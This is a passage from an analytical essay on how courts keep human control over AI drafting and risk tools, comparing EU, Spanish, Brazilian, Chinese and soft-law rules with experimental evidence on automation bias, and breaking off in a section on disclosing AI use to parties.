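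Suppose a judge receives an AI draft that dismisses a builder's claim for unpaid work because the limitation period has expired. The draft does not mention an email in the file in which the customer acknowledged the debt, and under the applicable law an acknowledgment restarts the period.

**Understanding and monitoring the system.** The judge must be able to understand the tool's relevant capacities and limitations and to watch for anomalies. Here it would help the judge to know whether the tool reads email attachments and how often it missed acknowledgments in testing. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would not help the judge know where to look. Monitoring is also hard for one person, because a judge who sees this error once a year may take it for bad luck. The court will notice a pattern only if its judges report errors to the same place.

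The judge must be able to **remain aware of automation bias**, the tendency to over-rely on the output. This is the weakest of the five abilities, because a judge may know about automation bias and still not search the emails when nothing in the draft suggests there is anything to find. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act focuses on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and will be hard to enforce on this point. It is hard to prove whether a judge was aware of the bias, even if the provider can prove that it displayed a warning.

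Effective control requires the judge to interpret the tool's output correctly. For a risk score, this means knowing what an eight out of ten measures. A draft judgment is easier to misinterpret because it is in ordinary legal prose and seems to need no interpretation. If the draft states that the builder produced no evidence of an acknowledgment, the tool may have searched the whole file, searched only the pleadings, or simply produced a sentence that is common in such judgments. The judge can know which happened only if the tool shows what it searched.

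**Disregarding or reversing the output.** This is technically easy, since the judge can delete the dismissal and find for the builder. But Article 14 regulates the software, so it does not stop a court's management from making it awkward for judges to reject the output.

**Stopping the system.** The Act refers to a "stop" button or a similar procedure. This suits machinery better than drafting, because a judge can close the document. Stopping matters more when a court generates drafts in batches. If the builder's claim is one of 300 similar cases, someone needs the power to hold back the other 299 drafts once a judge finds the missing email.

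All five are abilities that Article 14 does not require the judge to use. The article requires people to verify a result only in remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU lawmakers chose to make checking compulsory there but not in courts, perhaps because judicial procedure is mostly a national matter.

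### What falls on the software, the court and the judge

Under Article 14, the provider must build in whatever oversight measures are technically feasible, identify others for the deployer to carry out, or both. For a drafting tool, the built-in measures would sensibly include links to sources, a clear explanation of the tool's limits and full freedom to edit the draft.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a court, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. The article does not mention time, but a court that left its judges no time to review drafts would struggle to show that it had given them the necessary support.

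Courts must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Many appeals take longer than that, so a court that deleted its logs after six months could destroy evidence before the appeal judges asked for it. An appropriate period should probably last until the case is finally over.

The Act leaves the judge's own conduct mainly to other law, although it could affect that conduct indirectly. If a provider's instructions said that the judge must read the file before opening the draft, the court would have to take measures to ensure that judges did so. That would be a good rule, but it is odd for a software company to write rules of judicial conduct. Article 26 also leaves the court, as deployer, free to organise its own activities when it carries out such measures.

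These duties do not cover some tools that can mislead a judge. In the Commission's examples, a system that builds a chronology from the evidence is not high-risk if it does not evaluate the material. But if the chronology left out the customer's email, the judge could miss the fact just as easily as with a bad draft. The Commission would also exempt a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual points the draft does not address, provided it does not suggest the answers. This exemption is easier to defend because the judge has already analysed the case and the tool might well have found the email.

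### Spain's Instruction 2/2026

Spain regulates judges directly. Its judicial governing council, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, approved *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) on 28 January. The instruction took effect on publication two days later and covers every AI system that judges use in their judicial work.

The instruction requires human control that is "real, conscious and effective". AI may not act autonomously or replace the judge in making judicial decisions, assessing facts or evidence, or interpreting and applying the law. The judge has full and exclusive responsibility for the result. The word "conscious" is useful because it seems to exclude signing decisions out of habit, but the instruction defines none of the three words.

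It also forbids judges to use outputs that condition their freedom of judgment "directly or indirectly". Taken literally, this would rule out any useful draft, because a draft is useful only if it influences the judge. A more workable reading is that nobody may pressure the judge to follow the output.

**Approved tools.** Spanish judges may use only the AI systems provided by the public administrations responsible for justice or by Spain's judicial council. They may use other tools for preparation and study if all the material comes from public sources, but they may never enter case data. A judge can therefore ask a public chatbot to summarise a published Supreme Court ruling but cannot paste in a witness statement. Even with approved tools, judges may not profile people, predict their behaviour or assess their risk unless another law expressly allows it.

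The judge must give any AI draft of a judgment "personal, complete and critical" review and validation. The system may generate a draft only when the judge wants one, and the judge must be free to change all of it. The limit on when a draft may be generated is one of the best rules in the instruction because it lets the judge read the file and form a view before any draft exists, although it does not require the judge to do so.

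The instruction also provides that AI drafts never count as automated decisions, but a national council can't settle how EU data-protection law classifies them. A litigant could still rely on *SCHUFA* against a judge who always signs the draft.

**Audits.** The council audits the tools that the administrations supply and checks their quality. The instruction does not specify how often audits must take place, what standard they must apply, or whether outsiders will see the results. It also provides for no equivalent audit of tools that the council supplies. The council's documentation centre has supported some of the projects for drafting judgments, so the council may end up auditing systems it helped to develop. A government bill of March 2025 would make the council's data-protection directorate the market surveillance authority for high-risk court AI. Keeping these jobs within the judiciary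 protects judges from the executive, but it makes outside scrutiny of the audits more important.

Breaches of the Spanish instruction may lead to preventive or corrective measures, as well as any liability the Organic Law of the Judiciary provides for. The instruction creates no new offence, so a disciplinary body can punish careless reliance on AI only if it falls under an existing one. A judge in Spain has already been fined over the use of ChatGPT.

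Proving a breach will be harder than finding an offence that covers it, because approved systems must make their operations traceable but judges do not have to record what they checked. Judges will therefore probably be disciplined for visible mistakes, such as a fake citation, but not for signing a plausible draft without reading it. The council must offer training in AI, but judges do not have to take it, so their competence is not guaranteed.

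### Brazil's risk classes and register

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) assigns more of the work to the courts that build or buy the systems. Its *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), as adopted, requires the court to assess whether a system is high-risk or low-risk, preferably during testing. A national committee can change the classification or order an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. High-risk systems need regular audits and continuous monitoring, though auditors do not necessarily get unrestricted access to the source code.

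The council's Sinapses platform stores, tests, distributes and audits AI models, and serves as a register. If a court can't remove a discriminatory bias from a system, it must withdraw the system, cancel its registration and report why. The bar association and the public prosecutor's office can see the impact assessments when there are signs that a system violates fundamental rights, and they can ask the committee to consider an audit. Brazil's model is clearly better in this respect than Spain's instruction, which gives outsiders no such role.

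The resolution calls for human supervision that is "effective, periodic and adequate", adjusted to the system's risk and level of automation. It bans any system whose results a human cannot review, or that makes its user absolutely dependent on its proposals. It also bans using predictions of reoffending to justify decisions, ranking people by their behaviour to judge whether their testimony is plausible, and recognising emotions from biometric patterns.

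Article 2 is oddly drafted. It makes human participation and supervision at every stage a foundation of the resolution but exempts auxiliary tools for minor or procedural services "and for decision support". Read literally, the exception could cover an AI system that drafts judgments. That reading conflicts with the rest of the text. Under the preamble, generative AI in judicial decisions requires review and intervention by the judge, and the ban on unreviewable systems has no exception for decision support. The drafters probably meant only that a human need not supervise every step of an auxiliary tool's operation.

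The two councils differ on how far AI may be used to weigh evidence. The CNJ's *Anexo da Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) classifies tools that assess and weigh evidence in contested cases, or help the user to do so, as high-risk, which makes them lawful but subject to audit. Spain forbids judges to delegate this task to any tool. The annex describes these activities as ancillary, so a tool may carry out part of the assessment but probably may not settle what the evidence proves. Human control therefore depends on the quality of the audit in Brazil and on judges obeying the ban in Spain.

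Brazil is also more open to commercial products. According to Itabira Online, judges may use chatbots that meet the council's risk criteria, and the 15-member committee can assess whether free or paid tools on the market are suitable. That is realistic, given how many judges already use them. But a register and an audit can only establish that a tool is fit for use. They can't show whether the judge in a particular case opened the file. The automatic log that the current version of the resolution requires can't show this either, because it only records that the tool was used.

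### China's right to refuse

China's main statement on judicial AI is the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Under Article 5, AI may never decide in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Its results are for reference only, the decision-maker is accountable, and every user may decline AI assistance or stop using it. Under Article 6, the relevant authorities must be able to examine AI systems, and courts must ensure that each system's capabilities and limitations are explained in terms that users easily understand.

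On paper, this gives judges more authority to reject an output than Article 14 does, because it covers the choice to use AI at all. Article 10 of the same opinions weakens that authority by promoting AI systems that warn when a case departs from adjudicative standards and that inspect for judicial irregularities. Article 5 also allows AI results to inform the supervision and management of judges. A judge who rejects an AI draft may therefore have to explain to a superior why another system flagged the judgment.

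Such warnings serve a legitimate purpose, since similar defendants should get similar sentences and an unexplained departure can be a sign of corruption. But if judges have to explain why they reject the software's answer and never why they accept it, they will accept it more often. How strong this effect is in China depends on what superiors do with the warnings, which the opinions don't specify.

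The opinions are guidance, not legislation. The AI Justice Atlas, an Oxford project, found no dedicated Chinese statute on AI in criminal proceedings and described training as neither mandatory nor systematic. In September 2026 the court issued its first guidance on ruling in AI disputes. According to *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026), the guidance covers cases that arise from AI, such as those involving deepfakes and driverless car accidents. It does not cover judges' own use of AI.

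### What the soft law adds

The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) takes the opposite view from China's. Under its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), judges never have to specifically justify departing from an AI proposal, and courts should remove any mechanism that pressures them to do so. Judges must still give the parties reasons for the decision.

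The guidelines also say that judges need a critical and "even dissenting" attitude. They warn of a "bubble effect", in which a judge impressed by a system's apparent accuracy stops consulting the original case-law databases and the underlying documents. To prevent this, they recommend training in what the models do badly and in moving between AI and traditional sources. They call for tools that automatically validate legal citations, flag anything they can't verify, and are not designed to be as persuasive as possible.

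These recommendations matter because many European courts use general products, such as standard chatbots, that are unlikely to have all the safeguards CEPEJ wants. In October 2025 CEPEJ surveyed its network and got replies from 33 of 43 member states. Of the respondents, 46% said courts were using generative AI. Among those, 74% mentioned standard applications such as Copilot or ChatGPT, and 52% mentioned customised ones.

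CEPEJ is less convincing on when the AI should start work. It recommends that judges should not need to take any specific step to activate a system, because procedural law should determine its use in advance. This would make the use of AI more consistent, but a draft might be waiting when the judge first opens the file. Spain's rule that a draft appears only at the judge's request is safer, and CEPEJ comes closer to this by letting judges opt out of AI suggestions. A court could combine the two approaches by deciding in advance which cases get a draft and withholding it until the judge has noted a provisional view.

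There is a similar tension between review and speed. CEPEJ wants judges to review all outputs thoroughly, but it also expects generative AI to measurably improve response times, and it wants courts to be able to return to their old systems if AI does not improve the service. A court that measured only speed would reward judges for skipping the review. It should at least include the time spent checking outputs when it evaluates the tool.

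UNESCO launched the final version of its Guidelines in December 2025. They contain 15 principles and separate recommendations for judicial organisations and individual judges, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. The CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* lists meaningful human oversight, auditability and a clear allocation of responsibility among their subjects. Their influence will depend on whether courts turn them into rules. The CADE Project's *Paraguay adopts AI rules for courts, emphasising human oversight and transparency* reports that Paraguay's Supreme Court has adopted a policy in line with UNESCO's approach, under which humans keep full authority over judicial outcomes.

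The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Charter* (2026), adopted on 26 January, goes further and promises that humans will remain "in full control" of judicial procedures. The court also undertakes to comply with the AI Act as far as practically possible before its official dates, which matters more now that lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

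Under the charter, users must check the accuracy and completeness of AI outputs in each case, and report errors and even simple doubts. Completeness matters because every statement in the draft on the builder's claim could be accurate, and the judgment would still be wrong if it left out the email. Reporting doubts would also help the court find faults that no single judge could confirm.

The charter also requires anyone who gives unverified AI content to another person to label it as unverified. Without a label, a judge who receives a memo from a clerk may assume that the clerk checked it, while the clerk assumes that the judge will. The charter further requires that responsibility for each final document be clearly assigned internally, so that someone knows they must check it.

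### Which rules tell a judge how to check

Most of these instruments require judges to check AI output, but few explain how. Quebec's guidelines and the English guidance are among the most practical.

| Instrument | Force | What it asks of the judge | Help with method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding on providers from December 2027 | Nothing directly | Tools must make oversight possible |
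| Spain, Instruction 2/2026 | Binding on judges | Personal, complete and critical review | None |
| Brazil, Resolution 615/2025 | Binding on courts and judges | Review and intervention | Courts assess and audit the system |
| China, 2022 opinions | Guidance | Treat output as reference only | None |
| CEPEJ guidelines | Soft law | Thorough and critical review | Go back to original sources; validate citations |
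| CJEU charter | Internal commitment | Check accuracy and completeness | Two criteria, but no steps |
| Quebec guidelines | Soft law | Verify generated content | Compare it with the recording, transcript or document; optional self-assessment |
| English guidance | Soft law | Verify the output | Always read the underlying documents |

Spain's position is the most awkward because it threatens to discipline judges for an incomplete review without explaining what a complete one involves. Councils may be reluctant to explain this because detailed instructions on how to read a file come close to interfering with judicial independence. But a council could publish a recommended method without making every departure from it an offence, and a judge who followed the method would have a good defence.

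For the builder's case, such a method can be short. The judge reads both sides' submissions and notes a provisional view before asking for a draft. The judge then traces each finding of fact in the draft to the file and opens each cited authority in an official database. Those checks would catch inventions and misquotations, but not the missing email. To find that, the judge has to list the points in the losing side's case that could have changed the result and check whether the draft answers each one. If the builder's lawyer had argued that the customer acknowledged the debt, this check would reveal the gap. If the lawyer had missed the email too, the judge would find it only by reading the file.

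## Evidence on whether judges stay in control

Rules that require judges to review AI output rely on judges to catch its errors. Suppose a tool proposes outcomes in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 5% of them, and the reviewing judge catches 30% of the errors but wrongly overrides 2% of the correct proposals. The judge would correct 15 of the 50 errors but introduce 19 new ones, leaving 54 wrong outcomes. That 5.4% error rate is slightly worse than the 5% that would result from approving every proposal unread.

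The 35 missed errors come from over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong output, and the other 19 come from under-reliance, which means rejecting a correct one. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* notes that researchers had observed both by 2003 and called them "misuse" and "disuse". Court rules deal almost entirely with over-reliance, but in this example a judge could cut the error rate to 3.5% just by no longer overriding correct proposals.

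Review reduces errors only if the judge corrects more of them than the judge adds. In this example, the judge must catch more than 38% of the tool's errors. That threshold rises as tools improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly change. The same judge would cut the error rate of a tool that is wrong 20% of the time to 15.6%, but would raise that of a tool that is wrong 1% of the time to about 2.7%. Real judges would probably override a very good tool less often, but would probably also check less carefully for its rare mistakes.

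The calculation treats all errors as equally bad and assumes that each case has a right answer, which is doubtful in sentencing or when credibility is a close question. Still, it shows that a court needs to know how often the tool is wrong, how often judges notice, and how often they overturn a correct output. Surveys of how many judges use AI can't provide these rates. An experiment could measure all three, but most existing ones measure only one or two.

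### Risk scores in bail and sentencing

The longest record of judges working with algorithms comes from risk scores, which American courts used for years before chatbots existed. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed their use at sentencing, within limits. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on these scores. Most of the tools are simple formulas. For example, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts use before trial, adds up points for nine factors.

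Pretrial risk scores predict better than guessing, but not by much. When only one of two defendants went on to miss a hearing or be rearrested, the tools gave that defendant the higher score about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges who used the tools therefore had many errors to catch.

Judges also make errors of their own. In a 2018 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a more advanced model on bail cases and simulated what would have happened if courts had followed it. Missed hearings and other pretrial offences could have fallen by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, and seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. The simulation replaced the judges' choices with the model's, and no court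 has used the model that way.

A randomised trial of the PSA, with a sample of 1,891, provides the best evidence on what happens when judges see a score but are free to reject it. Judges who received the score made about as many errors about who would reoffend, in both directions, as judges who did not. Their decisions matched its recommendation 70% of the time. This figure does not measure how much they relied on the score, because a judge who ignored it would also have agreed with it in many cases, but it does show that they did not defer to it completely. This was probably fortunate, since the score alone misclassified more defendants than judges working alone, and following it every time would have made cash bail decisions too harsh.

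In Virginia, which introduced a score in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison, judges also departed from it often. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were more lenient than the score towards some groups, including young defendants, and that the score's influence fell over time. If judges had always followed its advice, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. It is hard to call every departure under-reliance, because youth is a traditional reason for mercy as well as a predictor of reoffending, and a sentencing judge may properly care about more than prediction. Departures also meant longer sentences for Black defendants, which is much harder to defend.

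An average effect near zero can also hide large differences between judges. Angelova and colleagues examined 62 judges who overrode a pretrial algorithm and found that some did better than its recommendations. Those judges considered aggravating circumstances and violent charges that the algorithm did not take into account. Judges who did worse tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address predicts little. A rule that encourages judges to override more often would help in some courtrooms and do harm in others.

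Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not show over-reliance and should ease fears that these tools cause automation bias. That is a fair reading of the American studies, but it applies poorly to AI drafts. A judge can ignore a risk score without effort, because it is one number beside a file the judge still has to deal with. A draft judgment supplies the facts, the law and the result, so a judge who rejects it has to redo that work.

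The American pattern does not hold everywhere, even for risk scores. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. The officials were surely right to agree in some cases, since these include prisoners rated as low-risk. But they saw the system's assessment before clicking one button to confirm it or another to modify it, and they never had to record a view of their own. American judges were used to making bail decisions without a score, which may be why they found the scores easier to ignore.

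*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (2026), a study of college admissions, cites fieldwork by Brayne and Christin in a police department and a criminal court. Professionals there resisted algorithmic tools, but where they did adopt them, discretion tended to move to less visible parts of the organisation. If a clerk decides what goes into a tool, counting how often the judge overrides it will miss part of the decision.

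### Pakistan's JudgeGPT

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the first large field experiment with generative AI in a national court system. The researchers worked with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, it searches 129,235 opinions and statutes, adds the ten best-matching passages to the prompt, and answers with footnotes that the judge can open.

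The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts, all volunteers and together about half of the country's trial judges, to one of three groups:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and six lectures on using it, which covered hallucinated citations and how to check sources;
- 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law;
- 182 received only the general course.

Judges who had the tool but took only the general course used it little, sending fewer than 50 prompts each on average over 40 weeks. Judges with targeted training sent more than 200 each on average.

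The best-known result, a 6.3% rise in resolved cases, comes from comparing districts rather than the three groups, because Pakistan publishes case numbers by district and not by judge. The researchers looked at the share of each district's judges who were assigned to JudgeGPT with targeted training in March 2024, and at how many cases the district had resolved by the end of that year. In the median district, that share was about 20%. The researchers estimate that such a district resolved 1,848 more cases than it would have with no such judges, compared with an average of about 29,200 a year.

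The judges in the other two groups did not start their courses until February 2025, after these data end. The 6.3% increase therefore reflects both the tool and the training, and some of it might have come from any course that interested the judges. The increase is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, they each resolved nearly a third more cases while prompting the tool about five times a week on average. Perhaps they passed on what they learned to colleagues. Or perhaps districts where many judges volunteered were already improving, although Mehmood and colleagues found little sign of this in earlier years. The effect may well be real, but other countries should not count on a similar increase.

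**Appeals.** Faster work did not lead to more appeals. Appeals averaged about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, and the rate was slightly lower where more judges had the tool and the training. The drop was under 1% in the median district and was not statistically significant after the strictest corrections, so it is safer to say that there was no detectable change.

Mehmood and colleagues take this as a sign that quality did not suffer, but appeals are a weak proxy for correctness. People appeal when they can afford to and think they might win. Some appeal against correct judgments to gain time, and many accept wrong ones. Losing parties are also least likely to notice the errors that matter most for control, such as a failure to find a helpful precedent. More polished reasons might persuade people not to appeal against a bad decision. Timing is also a problem, because parties to a case resolved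 in December 2024 may not have appealed until the following year. Reversal rates in higher courts would be more informative, but the researchers expect those to take several years to emerge.

**Writing quality.** Judges with the tool produced more text that a detector classified as AI-generated, and their opinions got no harder to read. To measure quality, the researchers had a language model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the experiment. The model preferred the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for judges without the tool. As a reasonable check on the method, two Pakistani lawyers reviewed a sample, and their combined verdict matched the model's 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. However, the difference is only weakly significant and comes from 259 judges who submitted opinions as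 part of their course. The bigger limitation is that an evaluator who compares two opinions can reward clear reasoning but can't tell whether the judge overlooked something in the file.

The chat logs bear most directly on whether judges stayed in control. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already decided the point and wanted JudgeGPT to write, edit or format the text. In another fifth, the judge asked for something much closer to judging: which decision was right, what the reasoning should be, or a complete order written with little guidance.

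Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not treat JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That is true of most prompts, but not of a fifth of them, which is a lot when the judge must perform the task personally. The logs don't show how serious this is, because a judge who has already reached a view and wants a second opinion sends much the same prompt as a judge who has no idea what to do.

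Judges given targeted training used the tool more for improving text and for summaries, and less for open-ended legal questions not tied to a particular statute or precedent. The comparison group had the tool but took only the general course. This is probably the most useful finding for court administrators, because it comes from a direct comparison of randomly assigned groups and because open-ended questions carry a higher risk of hallucination. The increased use for summaries is welcome only if judges still read the record.

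The experiment by Mehmood and colleagues is good evidence that judges will use AI if someone teaches them how, and fair evidence that courts get through more cases when they do. It provides very little evidence on whether those judges would have caught a mistake, because Mehmood and colleagues do not report how often JudgeGPT was wrong, how often judges opened the footnotes, or how many wrong answers ended up in judgments.

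### Default judgments in Los Angeles

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to measuring this, although its subjects were law students, not judges. A claimant can ask for a default judgment when the defendant does not respond. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so usually only the court is there to notice a defect. The court receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year, and its research attorneys have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen requirements.

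The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court, after human review, had granted default judgment to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. In 4% of the cases, a major defect, such as an expired limitation period, should have prevented judgment. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32%, the claimant should have had to correct the papers first. The worked example at the start of this section left out this baseline of human error. A court that rejects a tool for being wrong 5% of the time should know how often its own staff are wrong.

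The team then built a "Default Assistant" on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the system retrieves the relevant pages, extracts quotations and tables, and checks that they appear in the file. After this check, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and attaches the quotations.

In the controlled study, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. A random half saw the tool's recommendations. Their accuracy on the average requirement was 6.0% higher (5.3 percentage points), and they were 25.9% faster, which saved them about 13 seconds per requirement. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

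| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and limitation period | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence of agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
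| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The last two columns test the effect of human review. The students improved on the tool on six of the seven requirements. On the last one, they introduced more errors than they removed, as in the worked example. All these differences are small and may be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that the students did not spoil the tool's work than that they clearly improved it.

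**Over-reliance.** The students who used the tool caught most of its mistakes, so they did considerably better than the judge in the example. But they followed some wrong recommendations in cases that the unaided students got right. This happened across the requirements, though only in a few cases for each, and Worledge and colleagues accept that it is difficult to remove completely. The students gained more from accepting correct recommendations than they lost by accepting wrong ones.

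**Citations.** The researchers designed the tool around citations because earlier experiments had found that free-form explanations can make people rely more on wrong answers, while explanations that let them check the evidence can reduce that reliance. The results fit that view. The largest time savings were mostly on requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact, where a highlighted quotation helps most. But the study had no group that saw recommendations without citations, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the citations.

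Default judgments also suit this method unusually well. The claimant has to prove every point, so if the tool fails to find a document, it flags the requirement and a person looks for it. When a draft judgment misses a document, as in the builder's case, no flag prompts anyone to look for it.

It is hard to predict how working judges would compare with the students. Court staff who have handled hundreds of these cases may spot errors that a beginner would miss, or they may have stopped expecting any. The students had a checklist and more than twice as long per case as the court's attorneys. They also used the tool in a single four-hour session, whereas over-reliance could grow over months of mostly correct recommendations. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, which should help to answer this. That study will still concern fairly definite questions about dates, amounts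 and signatures, and not questions such as whether to believe a witness, where a judge has no highlighted quotation to check the answer against.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong output

Experimenters who plant errors in an AI's outputs know which outputs are wrong and can count how many the reviewers catch. No published experiment appears to have done this with sitting judges. Some have put a language model in the judge's place, as *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) did with GPT-4o, but that does not test human oversight. The nearest evidence comes from lay people and from experts in other fields.

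Agudo and colleagues asked lay people in Spain to assess defendants' guilt. In the first of two experiments, 150 participants each read three criminal cases with seven witness statements, all of which pointed the same way. They also received a wrong assessment from what they believed was an AI system, some before giving their own judgment and others afterwards. The wrong assessments made participants less accurate, particularly those who saw them before judging.

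This supports the advice to note a provisional view before opening an AI draft, as Quebec's optional self-assessment suggests. It may also explain some of the disagreement between studies. In a bail experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants committed to a prediction before seeing an algorithm's advice, and then changed it in only 7% of cases. In public bodies, people usually see the system's output before they reach their own view. Agudo and colleagues justify using lay participants by citing earlier work in which lay people behaved much like professionals. That is somewhat reassuring, although judges are trained to weigh testimony and have to give reasons for their decisions.

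Expertise alone does not seem to be enough. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI system. When the score was too harsh, the experts corrected it less fully if the label said AI, and their marks ended up 22% further from the objective rating than when the label said human. This is a problem for rules that rely on labelling AI content to make readers more careful. The EU Court of Justice's "unverified" label might work better, because it makes clear what still needs doing.

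Time pressure probably makes it harder for judges to stay in control. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, participants moved on average about halfway from their own estimate towards the AI system's, and the AI's estimate influenced them more when they were short of time. Moving halfway can be reasonable, since the average of two decent estimates is often better than either. For courts with heavy caseloads, the effect of time pressure is more worrying than the shift itself.

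### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed tools

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, has made the best-known case against relying on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are unable to perform the oversight that these policies expect of them.
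2. The policies nevertheless make it acceptable to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, since a human is supposed to catch the errors.
3. So oversight rules give a false sense of security, and they help agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm. These requirements go well beyond the European Data Protection Supervisor's warning against using a human reviewer to deflect blame.

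The newer evidence suggests that the first step is too strong as a general claim. The Los Angeles students caught most of the tool's errors, and American judges have been quite willing to reject risk scores. But this willingness doesn't show that judges override scores well. In the PSA trial, judges often departed from the score and still did no better than judges who never saw it. The experiments with planted errors are closer to what Green would expect. These results suggest that people can review AI output reasonably well when they have time, can check each answer against a source and have formed their own view first, though many courts provide none of these conditions.

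The second step has some support. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. People consider decisions by machines less fair, and giving a human the final say closed at least part of that gap. The participants evaluated the procedure without being shown that the human corrected anything. This is roughly the effect Green fears, because a court could gain public trust by adding a reviewer who approves every recommendation. The participants may value a person who listens and can answer for the result, even if that person catches few errors, so their response was not necessarily naive.

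The Los Angeles audit is the most serious difficulty for Green's proposal. A court that refuses every tool until it has evidence that oversight works keeps its current error rate. In debt cases, that means some people lose part of their wages to claims that should have failed. A fair test would compare the tool and its reviewer with the present system, including its errors, rather than require them to make no mistakes.

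His demand for evidence is still reasonable, but courts have mostly ignored it. Brazil audits its tools and the EU will require providers to make oversight possible, but none of the rules described so far requires a court to measure how many errors its judges catch. Airports routinely test their baggage screeners by projecting false images of weapons onto the X-ray display. A court could run a similar test with drafts for closed cases. Some drafts would contain a wrong limitation date, others would cite an invented precedent, and a few more would omit any mention of a key document. The rest would be correct, so that the court could also count wrongful overrides. Judges who agreed to take part would review the drafts in the time they normally have. The court should probably publish only the overall figures, since few judges would volunteer if a poor score could affect their chances of promotion.

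## Telling the parties that AI was used

Judges miss some of the errors in AI output, so it helps if someone else checks it too. The losing party knows the file and has a strong motive to find mistakes. But a party who doesn't know that the judge used AI has no reason to look for the errors AI tends to make, such as leaving out a document or misdescribing a precedent.

Disclosure means telling the parties or the public that the adjudicator used AI in a case, and for what. It is easily confused with explaining the tool, which means describing how the system reached its output and what part that output played in the decision. It also differs from giving reasons for the result, which a judge can do in full without mentioning AI. In the builder's case, the judge would disclose AI use by stating that a tool had summarised the emails. An explanation of the tool would add that it does not read attachments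 and that the finding about the debt rested on its summary. The reasons would be that the limitation period had expired and the customer had never acknowledged the debt.

### What triggers a duty to disclose

Of six systems with rules or proposals on the point, only Colombia's clearly requires judges to disclose AI use in individual cases.

| System | Trigger for disclosure by the judge | Force |
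|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Any use of generative AI; full details if it affects a substantive decision | Binding |
| Federal Court of Canada | None in individual cases; public consultation before the court uses AI to make judgments | The court's own commitment |
| Victoria, Australia | None for supportive uses; a public inventory of the courts' tools | Recommendation to the courts |
| US federal courts | None; users should consider whether to disclose, and to whom | Interim guidance |
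| California | None; judges should consider disclosure if AI creates content for the public | Recommended standard |
| New York | None among the policy's reported requirements | Internal policy, binding on judges and staff |

**Colombia.** The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's *Acuerdo PCSJA24-12243* (2024) calls its contents guidelines, but Article 1 requires all judges and court employees to comply, and a database at the Universidad de los Andes lists the instrument as mandatory. Under Article 10, judges must expressly report their use of generative AI in institutional work. If that use ends up affecting a substantive decision, they must record much more in the file or the decision:

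- the tool, model and provider, and the date of use;
- what they used it for, how they used it, and the prompts;
- a statement that they read, understood and accepted the terms of use;
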